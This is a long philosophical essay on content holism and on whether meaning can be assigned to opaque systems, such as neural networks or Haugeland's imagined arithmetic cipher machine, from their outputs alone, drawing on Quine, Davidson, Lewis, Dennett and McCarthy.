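# Content Holism and Opaque Systems: Assigning Meaning Without a Causal Account of the Internals

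## Content holism and the question about opaque systems

In the philosophy of mind and language, content holism is the view that what a belief or desire is about depends on its relations to many, perhaps all, of a person's other beliefs and desires. Philosophers developed it for people and their languages, but it also bears on opaque systems, whose outputs anyone can observe but whose internal causal organisation nobody understands. If content depends on how a system's states relate to one another, an observer may be able to say what an opaque system believes or means without examining its internals. Philosophers disagree about whether this follows, and about which facts about the internals an observer would still need.

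An intentional state is a state that is about something, such as a belief, desire, hope or intention. The term therefore covers more than acting "intentionally". The content of the state is what it is about, which English normally expresses in a "that" clause. Different attitudes can have the same content. *Donald Herbert Davidson*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the American philosopher of mind and action, gives the example of one person who hopes that snow is white and another who believes it without hoping it.

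### Why she took the umbrella

A woman takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain. The content of her belief, that it will rain, is logically related to other contents. It entails that water will fall from the sky and contradicts the thought that the day will stay dry. Together with her desire to stay dry, it is a reason for taking the umbrella. "Logical" is used broadly here to cover being a reason for something as well as strict entailment. The entailment takes no time, and it would hold even if nobody had ever thought about rain.

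A causal relation holds between events or states when one brings about or changes the other. The sight of dark clouds caused her belief, and the belief, or something in her brain that goes with it, set her arm moving towards the umbrella stand. Causal and rational relations can each occur without the other. Block (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Holism*, mentions depressing thoughts that lower a person's immunity and make her ill. The thoughts cause the illness but are not a reason for it. Conversely, a man may believe that the shop closes at noon on Sundays and that today is Sunday, yet still walk there at two o'clock because he never put the two beliefs together. Their contents entail that the shop is shut, but he never drew that conclusion.

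The word "because" in the sentence about the umbrella can both give the woman's reason, which makes her act sensible in light of what she believes, and report what caused her to act. When one billiard ball sets another rolling, the first ball's movement explains the second's but doesn't justify it.

Her belief about rain explains why she takes the umbrella only in combination with other beliefs and desires. She must also want to stay dry, believe that umbrellas keep rain off, believe that the thing in the stand is an umbrella, and expect to be outdoors. She must have no stronger conflicting desire, such as a wish to keep both hands free. A gardener with the same belief who wants to feel the rain on his face leaves the umbrella behind. The same act can also come from different beliefs, as when she expects sunshine and wants shade, or means to return the umbrella to its owner. An observer therefore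 cannot infer the belief from the act alone. Davidson concluded that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one by one from her words or choices. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "we make sense of particular beliefs only as they cohere with other beliefs", and with preferences, hopes, fears and the rest.

### Holism, atomism and the view between them

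A belief explains actions only together with other mental states, but this doesn't show that its *content* depends on them. A key opens a door only together with a lock, yet it has the same shape whatever lock it is put in. Holists make the further claim that a belief's content does depend on its connections. Suppose that the woman's supposed belief about rain had none of its usual connections. She would not conclude from it that the streets will be wet, would not give it up on seeing a clear sky all day, and would not treat it as a reason to bring in the washing. It is hard to say what would then make it a belief about rain.

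Content holism is the view that a state's content depends on its relations to many or all of the system's other states. As Block describes it, a belief's place in a web of beliefs determines its content. The web may be a single theory or, for more sweeping holists, everything the person believes. Holists about linguistic meaning make a parallel claim about sentences, and Block treats the two claims as aspects of one view.

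The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses a strong definition of holism, on which a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. Critics object that two people could then hardly ever mean the same thing. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, separates this instability from holism, which is only the thesis that contents are a function of their relations to one's other sentences and beliefs. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* shows how holism can hold without the instability. Suppose that what a man means by "mug" is whatever set of objects makes most of his mug-beliefs true. All of those beliefs help to settle the set, but it will probably stay the same if he changes his mind about whether his favourite mug is in the kitchen or the study. This looser dependence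 is enough for the question about opaque systems.

Atomism, the opposite view, holds that a state can have its content whatever other states the system has. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that there could even be minds with only one belief. Atomists usually explain a state's content by causes outside the head instead of by the web. In the version that *Reference and Naturalism* describes, an inner symbol means *horse* because its occurrences vary with the presence of horses, so that it carries information about them. Such accounts have difficulty explaining error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in the survey article *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause the same neural state. If whatever causes the state belongs to its content, then the state means *fly or bee*, and the frog is never wrong. Some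 atomists have tried counting only causes under optimal conditions, or only those present while the symbol was being learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such repair has convincingly excluded the causes of mistakes from a symbol's meaning. Causal accounts also have difficulty with words such as "of" and "unless", since no single thing in the environment triggers them in the way that a cat might trigger "cat".

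Molecularism lies between these two views and holds that only a small set of relations matters to content. "Bachelor" might depend mainly on "man" and "married", and "and" on a couple of rules of inference. Many people find this position natural, but it is hard to say which relations belong to the set. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to be part of the meaning, while the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment" does not. To draw that line in general, molecularists appear to need the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Quine attacked this distinction, and some philosophers have argued from his attack to holism: if some inferences count and no principled line separates them from the others, then all of them count. Block points out that this argument is fallacious as it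 stands. It doesn't follow that everybody is bald just because no principled line separates bald people from hairy people, though molecularists still have to explain which inferences matter.

### Quine and the joint testing of beliefs

Historically, the main motive for holism came from a point about evidence. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine (1951) argued for confirmation holism, the view that experience never tests statements one at a time. They face what he called "the tribunal of sense experience" as a single body. He was rejecting the idea that each statement has its own set of possible experiences that would support it or count against it.

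The umbrella case illustrates his point. The woman believes that it will rain by noon, and at noon the pavement outside her window is dry. She can give up the belief, or she can keep it and suppose that her clock is fast, that an awning covers that stretch of pavement, or that the rain was too light to see from upstairs. The dry pavement refutes her beliefs as a set, so she has some choice about which one to drop. Quine extended this to all statements. He held that a person can hold any statement true whatever happens if she changes enough elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination if necessary, and that no statement is safe from revision, including the laws of logic. In practice, people change as little as they can. An odd sight on Elm Street makes them reconsider whether there are brick houses there, without revising their beliefs about physics.

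Quine argued that someone who revises one statement must revise others because of their "logical interconnections". He also counted the logical laws as further statements inside the system, open to revision with the rest.

Confirmation holism is a thesis about evidence, so getting from it to content holism takes a further step, which Block sets out. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that the meaning of a sentence is its method of verification. If meaning is a matter of confirmation, and statements can be confirmed only together, then they have meaning only together. Anyone who rejects the positivists' premise can accept everything Quine observed about clocks and pavements and remain an atomist. Other arguments for holism don't need that premise. A physics student learns "force", "mass" and "kinetic energy" together, by solving problems with them, because they can't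 be defined in words she already knows. This suggests that the terms also get their meaning together, although an atomist may reply that it shows only how people come to understand them.

### Four claims that lie close together

From holism it is a short slide to the conclusion that an observer can interpret an opaque system from outside. The slide passes through four claims:

1. The content of an intentional state depends on its relations to other states.
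2. Those relations are logical rather than causal.
3. Intentional descriptions, in terms of what a system believes, wants and intends, are incommensurable with mechanistic descriptions, in terms of its parts and how they act on one another. The two answer to different standards, so no strict laws connect them.
4. An observer can assign content to a system's states without knowing its internals.

Hardly anyone would dispute the weak form of claim 4, that we can assign content to a system without knowing how its internals work. People could tell one another's beliefs from words and conduct for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. But they could assume that other people were built much like themselves, and nobody can assume that about a machine. The strong form is that nothing about the internals could show that a well-supported assignment of content is mistaken. Only the strong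 form would make the inside of an opaque system irrelevant to meaning, and none of the other three claims entails it.

Many content holists think that causal relations settle content. Functionalists, for instance, hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. The belief that one will win the lottery differs from the desire to win it because only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari. Block shows how quickly such a theory becomes holistic. Suppose one person's pains make him say "darn" and another's make her say "damn". If every difference of that sort counts, their pains differ in causal role, and so do their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, likewise takes the meaning of an expression to be its role in the complete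 system of expressions, which he regards as internal. A holist of this kind has good reason to examine a system's internals, since many of the relations are there. Behaviour gives her evidence about those relations, but internal evidence could overturn the conclusions she draws from it.

Claim 2 has two readings, and moving between them can make it look stronger than it is. On the milder reading, logical relations determine *which* state a state is. A person's belief is the belief that it will rain because of what it entails, what it contradicts and what it gives her reason to do, but it can also have causes and effects. Similarly, a chess piece is a bishop because of the rules for moving it, but a hand still has to push it across the board. Davidson seems to have had something like this in mind. *Davidson's Holism* quotes his remark that his form of holism "is mainly a logical constraint".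 On the stronger reading, beliefs, desires and acts have no causal relations to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to mid-twentieth-century followers of Wittgenstein. They took a causal explanation to show that an event falls under a law, as when the behaviour of gases under pressure explains why a kettle whistles. An explanation by reasons fits an act into a larger pattern of rational behaviour without mentioning a law, so they concluded that it was independent of causes. Davidson opposed them because he held that reasons are causes.

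Under the milder reading, the strong form of claim 4 clearly does not follow. We can know by logic that rain entails falling water, but not whether this woman, or this machine, believes that it will rain. That is a further fact about her or it, and claim 2 does not address whether an observer can establish it from conduct alone. The stronger reading comes closer to supporting the strong form, because if intentional states have no causal relations to one another, a map of the causes inside a system would seem irrelevant. But it does not establish whether outward conduct is enough to pick out one set of contents. It is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary practice of taking what people say as evidence of what they think, which seems to assume that the thinking helped produce the words.

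Incommensurability also falls short. Davidson based it on what he called the "disparate commitments" of the two schemes: anyone who attributes beliefs must treat the person as largely rational, and physics has no such requirement. That rules out strict laws but not rough regularities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Davidson allowed for true generalisations linking the mental and the physical, as long as they were not mistaken for laws. Rough regularities are often good evidence. Doctors take temperatures to check for infection, for example, although no strict law connects the two. And even if content could not be inferred from mechanism, it would not follow that it could be inferred from outputs.

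Even together, the three claims don't entail the strong form of claim 4. That also requires the premise that a system's observable behavior, correctly interpreted, determines which intentional states it has. This premise is a substantial thesis about the mind, and it doesn't follow from holism.

### In what sense a neural network is opaque

Much of the present interest in the question comes from artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A network consists of many simple units in layers, with a number, the weight, on each connection between them. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on:

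*activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)*

If a unit has the weights 2 and −1 and receives 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 2. A common choice of *f* leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit passes on 2, which is its activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

Training sets the values of the weights, so nobody writes them in by hand. A procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far its output falls short of the goal, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the initial goal is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Later training adapts the model to conversation.

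A network is far easier to examine than a brain in one respect, because anyone who has the file can print every weight and check the arithmetic from the first layer to the last. But a complete list of the weights, though a mechanistic description of a sort, doesn't show which patterns do which job. No programmer entered a rule that connects rain with umbrellas, no label marks where such a connection might be, and the information is typically in patterns across many units. Knowing the training goal isn't enough either, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it does. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else.

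Researchers can investigate a network's internals, at least piecemeal, so opacity comes in degrees. For example, a language model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is". To see whether it keeps track of the plural subject, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state. Millière and Buckner report work in which erasing information about number from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. How such facts about the internals bear on content is a further question.

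The two main camps disagree on this point. Interpretationists hold that to have an intentional state is to be best interpreted as having it. An interpretation is a systematic assignment of contents to a system's states or outputs, and it must obey the principle of charity, which requires treating the system as largely consistent, rational and right about obvious matters. For the purest interpretationists, no discovery about the weights could overturn an interpretation that fits everything the system does and would do, so the strong form of claim 4 is true. Representationalists hold that a belief or a desire requires an inner state that carries the content and helps to cause behaviour. They can also be holists and use outputs as evidence, but they accept that findings about a system's internals could overturn an assignment of content. Millière and Buckner find both approaches in the current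 literature on language models. The camps can agree about the woman with the umbrella, since her conduct makes sense as a whole and few people doubt that something in her head helped to produce it. They disagree about systems whose conduct makes just as much sense but whose internals are unknown, or are known to be nothing like hers.

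## An unknown arithmetic machine: meaning assigned from outputs

Arithmetic makes a good first case because people agree about which equations are true and can easily check an interpretation. In *Semantic engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland imagines that someone finds a machine and has no idea how it works. The machine prints strings made from the ten digits, the four operation signs and the equals sign. Two of its outputs are "=5=1÷" and "71÷92×". These strings are nonsense if the signs have their usual meanings, and Haugeland calls them "arithmetic salad".

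But the usual way of reading the signs is only a convention, and the outputs might be in code. Haugeland tries two schemes that each give every sign one of the fifteen ordinary meanings.

| Printed sign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | − | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False scheme | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
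| True scheme | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both schemes turn all six of his sample outputs into things that look like equations.

| Output | False scheme | True scheme |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9÷9=8 | 1+1=2 |
| 71÷92× | 1=83+7 | 9=27÷3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98−6=62 | 12×4=48 |
| =61=040 | 90=94×4 | 10=16−6 |
| +1−5940 | 5=6÷3×4 | 5=4+7−6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2×6=7÷9 | 8−4=3+1 |

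The third output, "=÷3−1−8", means 12×4=48 under the true scheme, where "=" means one, "÷" means two, "3" means times, "−" means four, "1" means equals and "8" means eight. Under the false scheme, the same string means 98−6=62, which is incorrect. The fourth output, "=61=040", works the same way, and means 10=16−6 under the true scheme.

### From a trillion schemes to two

The first sign can have any of fifteen meanings, the next any of the remaining fourteen, and so on. The number of schemes is therefore 15! (15 × 14 × … × 1), or 1,307,674,368,000. Haugeland puts it at over a trillion.

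The first output on its own does little to identify the right scheme. "=5=1÷" could mean 1+1=2, but 3×3=9 and 5−5=0 fit equally well. Even "5" could be the equals sign, as in 7=7+0. In all, 75 readings of the output's four different signs make it true. Each reading leaves the other eleven signs unassigned, so about three billion schemes remain possible.

Haugeland doesn't work through the rest of the elimination, but it can be done with pencil and paper. Every equation needs an equals sign, and "1" is the only sign that appears in all six outputs, so "1" must mean equals. This rules out 7=7+0 as a reading of the first output. If the first output meant 5−5=0, then "÷" would mean zero and the right-hand side of "71÷92×" would begin with a zero, which no choice of meanings for the other signs could make a true equation in ordinary notation. If it meant 3×3=9, the third output would begin with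 39. The nearest fit is 39+4=43, but "8" would then have to mean three, and "=" already means three.

If the first output means 1+1=2, the third output begins with 12 and can only be 12×3=36 or 12×4=48. The sixth output rules out 36, because it would then have to be 6−3=2+1 or 6÷3=1+1, and other signs already mean two and one. So the third output is 12×4=48, the sixth is 8−4=3+1, and the second can only be 9=27÷3. Given the fourth output, the sign "6" must then mean zero. All other readings of the first output eventually fail.

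The signs "0" and "+" remain, and the meanings left for them are five and six. Haugeland assigns six to "0" and five to "+". Swapping these meanings turns the fourth output into 10=15−5 and the fifth into 6=4+7−5, which are also true. The six outputs therefore rule out all but exactly two of more than a trillion schemes, and Haugeland mentions only one of the two.

The finder never decodes a sign in isolation. Her evidence that "×" means three is that 8−4 has to equal something plus one, and that evidence is no better than her readings of "8", "4", "−", "5" and "=". So far, this is holism only about evidence. Haugeland moves towards holism about meaning when he says that nothing about formal tokens in themselves makes one scheme better than another.

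### Why a true reading is more than a convenience

If the six strings were random, it is very unlikely that even one of the 1.3 × 10¹² available schemes would make them all true. Under any given scheme, fewer than one in a thousand random strings of five to seven signs is a true equation, so six random strings would all be true less than once in 10¹⁸ tries. Across all the schemes, the chance that at least one fits all six is roughly one in a million at most. Haugeland describes an interpretation that makes a system's outputs true as "a rare and special discovery".

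He also points out that such an interpretation supports predictions in both directions. Someone who trusts the machine can learn new facts about numbers from what it prints, and someone who knows arithmetic can predict what it will print. Suppose that it has printed "7401" and is about to finish the string. Under the true scheme, the fragment means 9−6=, so the next sign should be "×", which means three. The next sign also distinguishes the two surviving schemes, because if "0" means five, the fragment is 9−5= and the next sign should be "−", which means four. The shapes alone give no clue to the next sign, and the false scheme doesn't help because its readings are randomly false.

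Haugeland's most important consideration is that interpreting something means making sense of it. An occasional false output can count as a mistake, but if nearly all the outputs are false, and randomly so, they are not claims about numbers at all and the interpretation has failed.

The finder hasn't opened the machine, but her prediction rests on the causal assumption that whatever produced the first six strings will keep working in the same way. A loop of paper tape repeating those six strings would have given her the same evidence so far, but it would never print "7401". She needs no account of the mechanism, but she does need reason to think that it is steady and that its output depends on more than what somebody happened to punch into a tape.

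### What takes the place of truth

Most meaningful talk isn't arithmetic. It includes questions and commands, which are neither true nor false, and even a true statement can be a bad reply. Outside mathematics, Haugeland uses the looser requirement that outputs make reasonable sense given the system's earlier inputs and its other outputs. He doubts that anyone can define "making sense" precisely, but he describes several things it involves.

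One constraint on interpretation is rationality. If a system has certain sentences on record, it should produce their obvious consequences fairly easily and tend to remove conflicts among them. Another is a reliable connection with the surroundings through transducers, devices that turn physical events into signs or signs into physical events, much as eyes and muscles do. If a sign regularly appears when a rabbit runs past, interpreting it as a report of a flaming giraffe is probably a mistake. When a sign supposedly expresses a decision to do something, the system should normally do it.

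Conversation also requires cooperation. "It is Springfield" and "I don't know" are both sensible answers to a question about the capital of Illinois. Even "Chicago" makes more sense than an irrelevant truth such as 2+7=9. Particular kinds of speech have their own conditions. If a system constantly produced apparent orders without authority, or apparent offers to sell Mars, it would be hard to interpret it as ordering or selling. Haugeland admits that the list is motley, and he regards the lack of a better account as one of the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

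These standards make an interpretation of an opaque system harder to test than the cipher, because sense, unlike truth in arithmetic, comes in degrees. They also require causal facts, since the rabbit test depends on what was in front of the machine when the sign appeared, though not on how the machine is wired.

Haugeland had earlier used the term "intentional black box" for a system whose inputs and outputs make sense together under a systematic interpretation, whatever goes on inside it. The term belongs to his account of cognitivism, which Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, describes as roughly the position that intelligent behaviour can be explained only by internal cognitive processes, meaning rational thought in a very broad sense. For a cognitivist, then, interpreting the box's outputs establishes what needs explaining, and the explanation lies in the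 processes inside it. That explanation will refer to states that have meanings, and it won't much resemble the quantitative laws of mathematical physics. In a December 1977 draft of his comments on the paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy agreed that equations aren't the main way to describe mental processes, and added that the same is true of digestion.

McCarthy's later version, *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978), distinguishes competence cognitivism, in which the output of a mental process relates to its input as a conclusion does to its premises, from performance cognitivism, which adds that the mechanism actually carries out a deduction. When a cyclist leans into a bend, a competence cognitivist can describe the lean as a conclusion that follows from the laws of motion and her wish to stay upright. A performance cognitivist would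 also have to claim that something in her head derived it. McCarthy accepted performance cognitivism for some mental phenomena and competence cognitivism for many more. He noted that critics who say the brain produces some results too fast for deduction are arguing only against performance cognitivism.

The person who found the arithmetic machine has shown that its outputs are related to one another in the same way as truths of arithmetic, which is a fact about its competence. She hasn't shown that it adds and multiplies, because a long enough stored list of answers would have passed every test so far.

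McCarthy thought that understanding involves something internal. He conjectured that a person can handle symbols by rules she has learned, or translate them into her "internal language", and that only translation lets her combine them freely with everything else she knows. Without translating them, she has the information but doesn't understand it, and the main symptom is that she misses conclusions that seem obvious to people who do. On this view, observers can find evidence of understanding in her behaviour if they test her on more than the original task.

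### Radical interpretation

Haugeland stipulated that the finder knew the outputs were assertions and could guess that they were about numbers. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a case with neither advantage. He called it "radical translation", in which a linguist meets speakers of a language that has no dictionary and no known relatives.

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means something like "There's a rabbit". To test the guess, he must first work out which responses mean yes and which mean no, and then ask "Gavagai?" in the presence of rabbits, hares and empty grass. He collects the circumstances in which speakers agree to the sentence and those in which they reject it, which together make up what Quine called its stimulus meaning. Haugeland's rabbit test is, by his own account, essentially Quine's requirement that a translation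 preserve stimulus meaning. Next, the linguist can identify some logical words. An expression that turns agreement into rejection whenever anyone adds it to a sentence is a good candidate for "not". To translate the rest of the language, he must divide sentences into words and pair the words with English ones, which requires guesses that go well beyond his evidence.

Donald Davidson, who had learned much of this from Quine, asked in 1973 what an interpreter would have to know to understand a speaker from scratch. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Suppose a woman holds "Piove" true when it rains near her and not otherwise. The interpreter tentatively infers that "Piove", when she says it, is true if and only if it is raining near her at the time. If she accepts "Non piove" just when she rejects "Piove", he has a first clue to what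 "non" means. He wants a theory that uses a limited stock of words and rules to state the conditions under which each sentence she could utter would be true.

Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what she believes. If the woman says "Piove" on a dry afternoon, the word may not mean rain, or it may mean rain and she has mistaken the noise of a lawn sprinkler for it. The interpreter could work out the meanings if he knew her beliefs, or the reverse, but he starts out knowing neither.

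The interpreter starts with the principle of charity. He assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, which holds her beliefs roughly steady while he works out what her words mean. Once he has interpreted many of her sentences, he can conclude that she is mistaken about the sprinkler. The finder of the machine did the same thing when she looked for a scheme that made the outputs true. Haugeland thinks "charity" is a peculiar misnomer because it suggests generosity. For Davidson, the speaker could not be wrong about anything without a background of shared truths, so the interpreter has no choice but to assume one.

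The principle also leads Davidson to interpretationism. Stueber (2019) explains in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* that, for Davidson, the principles that guide someone in attributing mental states also show what those states consist in. Stueber concludes that the contents of a speaker's mind don't depend on her internal states alone, because an interpreter takes into account how she is causally connected to her environment. Davidson's interpreter can therefore ignore her neurons but has to consider her surroundings, such as the rain. If two women had identical brains, but one had always lived among rabbits and the other among convincing mechanical copies, the interpreter could have grounds for giving their words different meanings.

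Replying to Davidson in 1974, David Lewis started instead from every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what is in his head, and asked how we could find out what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, the philosopher Adam Pautz frames this as the question of how far the non-intentional facts about Karl determine the intentional ones, and by what constraints. Lewis's constraints include a more forgiving version of charity, on which Karl should believe what someone with his evidence and training ought to believe, so an interpreter can expect him to share his teachers' errors. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

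*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour, whereas Lewis's can use any physical fact. Lewis's programme is therefore compatible with examining a network's mechanisms, and the findings could play a key part in deciding what the network believes. Lewis doesn't say that an interpreter has to look inside Karl before reaching any reasonable view of him, but on his account, unlike Davidson's, an interpreter who refuses to look is ignoring evidence.

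### When two schemes fit everything

Two schemes fit all six of Haugeland's outputs, but a seventh output distinguished them. In his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, Quine argued that a language can have rival schemes that no further evidence will distinguish.

"Gavagai" might mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at one points at the other. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he must ask in the speaker's language, and a rival translator can take the word for "same" to mean "belongs to the same animal as". A yes then fits both translations. Holism helped the finder of the machine narrow down a scheme, but here it means the rival translator can always make up for an odd reading of one word by adjusting another.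 Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a related point with the invented word "tove". Someone who points at a pencil and says "This is tove" could be telling a learner that it is a pencil, or that it is round, wooden or hard.

The arithmetic machine also has permanent rival schemes of this kind, if schemes can do more than shuffle the ordinary meanings. In one, every numeral stands for double its usual number, so the machine's "twelve" means 24. Plus, minus and equals keep their ordinary meanings, but "times" means "multiply and then halve", and "divided by" means "divide and then double". The third output, ordinarily read as 12×4=48, now means that 24 multiplied by 8 and then halved is 96. The second, ordinarily read as 9=27÷3, now means that 18 is 54 divided by 6 and then doubled. Both are still true. Every statement the machine could print has the same truth value on either reading, so no future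 output can decide between them. Later arguments about reference extend this method from numbers to objects of any kind.

Wiring the machine to a gate so that it counts sheep doesn't settle whether a sign means 12 or 24. If the machine prints the sign after twelve sheep go through, we can read it as 12 sheep or as 24 half-sheep.

How much this matters depends on what one wants from an interpretation. Davidson compared rival schemes to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The doubled reading preserves which outputs are true and which follow from or contradict others. If those relations are all there is to content, the two readings are one interpretation in two notations. Quine drew the harsher conclusion that there is no fact about what a speaker means beyond what all successful translations have in common.

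Other philosophers find it obvious that "twelve" means twelve and conclude that an interpreter needs more than outputs and logic. Following Lewis, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations, and it argues that only speakers' intentions and other attitudes can determine which one is right. English words have standing meanings because a community has conventions for using them, and those conventions could have been different. By this standard the finder has found a use for her machine, or at best recovered the intentions of whoever built it, but she hasn't discovered what it means.

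That argument also raises a problem for people, however. If marks need intentions to fix their meaning, what fixes the contents of the intentions? A Quinean will reinterpret a person's intention to talk about 12 and not 24, along with the rest of that person's thoughts. Those who appeal to intentions therefore need an account of how thoughts get their content that doesn't rely on interpretation. The causal theories that atomists favour are among the available accounts, but a rabbit and its undetached parts cause much the same things, so it isn't obvious that causes can distinguish thoughts about one from thoughts about the other.

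*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers' difficulty in working out what a black-box algorithm really designates with the predicament of Quine's linguist. In practice, engineers rarely worry about undetached rabbit parts. They more often face a coarser uncertainty, like that of the machine's finder after the first output, when billions of readings are still open but further tests could exclude them.

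### How a mechanism can respect logic

The cipher shows that a machine's outputs can be logically related. It is less clear how a machine could produce such outputs except by luck, since logical relations don't cause anything.

Thomas Hobbes claimed in the seventeenth century that "reasoning is but reckoning". Haugeland explains why the idea took three hundred years to catch on. Particles always follow the laws of physics, but people often have to work at being reasonable. Applying a rule of reason correctly also seems to depend on what the thoughts mean, so it looks as if something has to understand them and apply the rules. If that something is a homunculus, a little person in the head, then its own thinking needs explaining, and the theory hasn't explained how reasoning works.

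The computational reply begins with formal systems. Like a game, a formal system has tokens, a starting position, and rules for which moves are legal. The rules refer only to the shapes and positions of the tokens, so a machine can follow them. One such rule for the cipher is to take any string and swap whatever stands to the left of "1" with whatever stands to the right, which turns "=5=1÷" into "÷1=5=". A device that matched shapes could do this without any information about numbers. Under the true scheme, "1" means equals, so the device has gone from 1+1=2 to 2=1+1. It will never go from a truth to a falsehood, because the two sides of an equation can always change places.

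A second rule is just as mechanical: exchange the signs on either side of "4". It turns "84−1×5=", which means 8−4=3+1, into "−481×5=", which means 4−8=3+1. Since "4" means minus, this rule can turn truths into falsehoods. We need the interpretation to tell which of the two rules is sound, because the shapes of the signs don't show it.

Sound rules preserve truth. If the starting strings are true and every rule is sound, then everything the machine prints is true, even though it never uses the strings' meanings. As Haugeland puts it, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He calls such a machine a semantic engine, a term he takes from Daniel Dennett.

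This answers the argument that no mechanism can reason because logical relations aren't causal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because although entailment doesn't move a machine's parts, someone can build a machine whose parts move in ways that match the entailments. That match is a causal fact about the device. A designer has to produce it by choosing the exchange around "1" over the exchange around "4", or training or evolution has to do the equivalent.

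Someone who knows a machine's mechanism may still not understand what the machine is doing. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing button *a* on one box always makes a red light flash on the other, and pressing button *b* always makes a green one flash. Scientists run billions of trials without an exception. They then trace the signals inside the boxes but find nothing common to all the signals that cause a red flash. The builders eventually explain that button *a* sends a sentence that is true according to the first box's database, and button *b* sends a false one. The second box checks each sentence against its own database. The scientists had a causal account but no interpretation, which is the reverse of the finder's position with the arithmetic machine.

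Haugeland cautions against generalizing from semantic engines for mathematics and logic, which are a narrow sample of intelligence. People are "both less and much more" than automatic preservers of truth. In conversation, the rules would have to preserve good sense, or "nonasininity", and nobody knows how to write such rules. He also distinguishes two objections to the whole project. Some critics say that a semantic engine could behave perfectly and still be a hollow shell, lacking something else that understanding requires. Others doubt that one could ever behave well enough to raise that issue. We can answer only the second objection by building better machines, because the first already allows for perfect behavior.

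McCarthy found mood the hardest case in Haugeland's challenge. He imagined that melancholy is a high level of a chemical, "melancholine", in the blood, and asked how a chemical could alter which long-term goals seem worth pursuing. He thought it implausible, as a description of what moods feel like, that a person notices she is melancholy and follows a rule that melancholy people should list what could go wrong. Alternatively, the chemical might make some sentences come to mind more often or more urgently and hold others back. That could be enough to change a conclusion because, as McCarthy pointed out, we sometimes draw one conclusion from part of our information and the opposite one from a larger part. A melancholy person could then reason sensibly from the sentences that came to mind and still reach a conclusion she would reject if she considered everything she knew.

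## Reasons an agent has but does not act on

A woman may have two reasons for turning on the television. Her favourite programme is about to start, and she is lonely and would like some company. Suppose she turns it on only because she is lonely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to explain Davidson's distinction between having a reason for an act and acting for that reason. An interpreter could correctly assign both desires to her and still not know which of them moved her, because either would make the act sensible. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson held that the difference is causal. On this view, her loneliness caused her to turn the set on, and her wish to see the programme didn't. If he was right, the contents of a person's states can't explain what she does on their own.

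Davidson was arguing against the prevailing opinion. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling.

### The logical connection argument

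Their best-known argument has three steps:

1. A cause must be logically independent of its effect.
2. A reason is not logically independent of the action that it explains.
3. Therefore, a reason is not a cause of the action that it explains.

The first premise goes back to David Hume, who held that we learn what causes what from experience, not reflection. Nobody could work out that a spark will make gunpowder explode just by thinking about gunpowder. The second premise rests on how we identify reasons and actions. We specify a desire by mentioning the action that would satisfy it, and we count behaviour as action only if it is the kind of thing that reasons can make intelligible. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, illustrate this with a man on a cliff. Being blown off by the wind is something that happens to him, but jumping is something he does for reasons.

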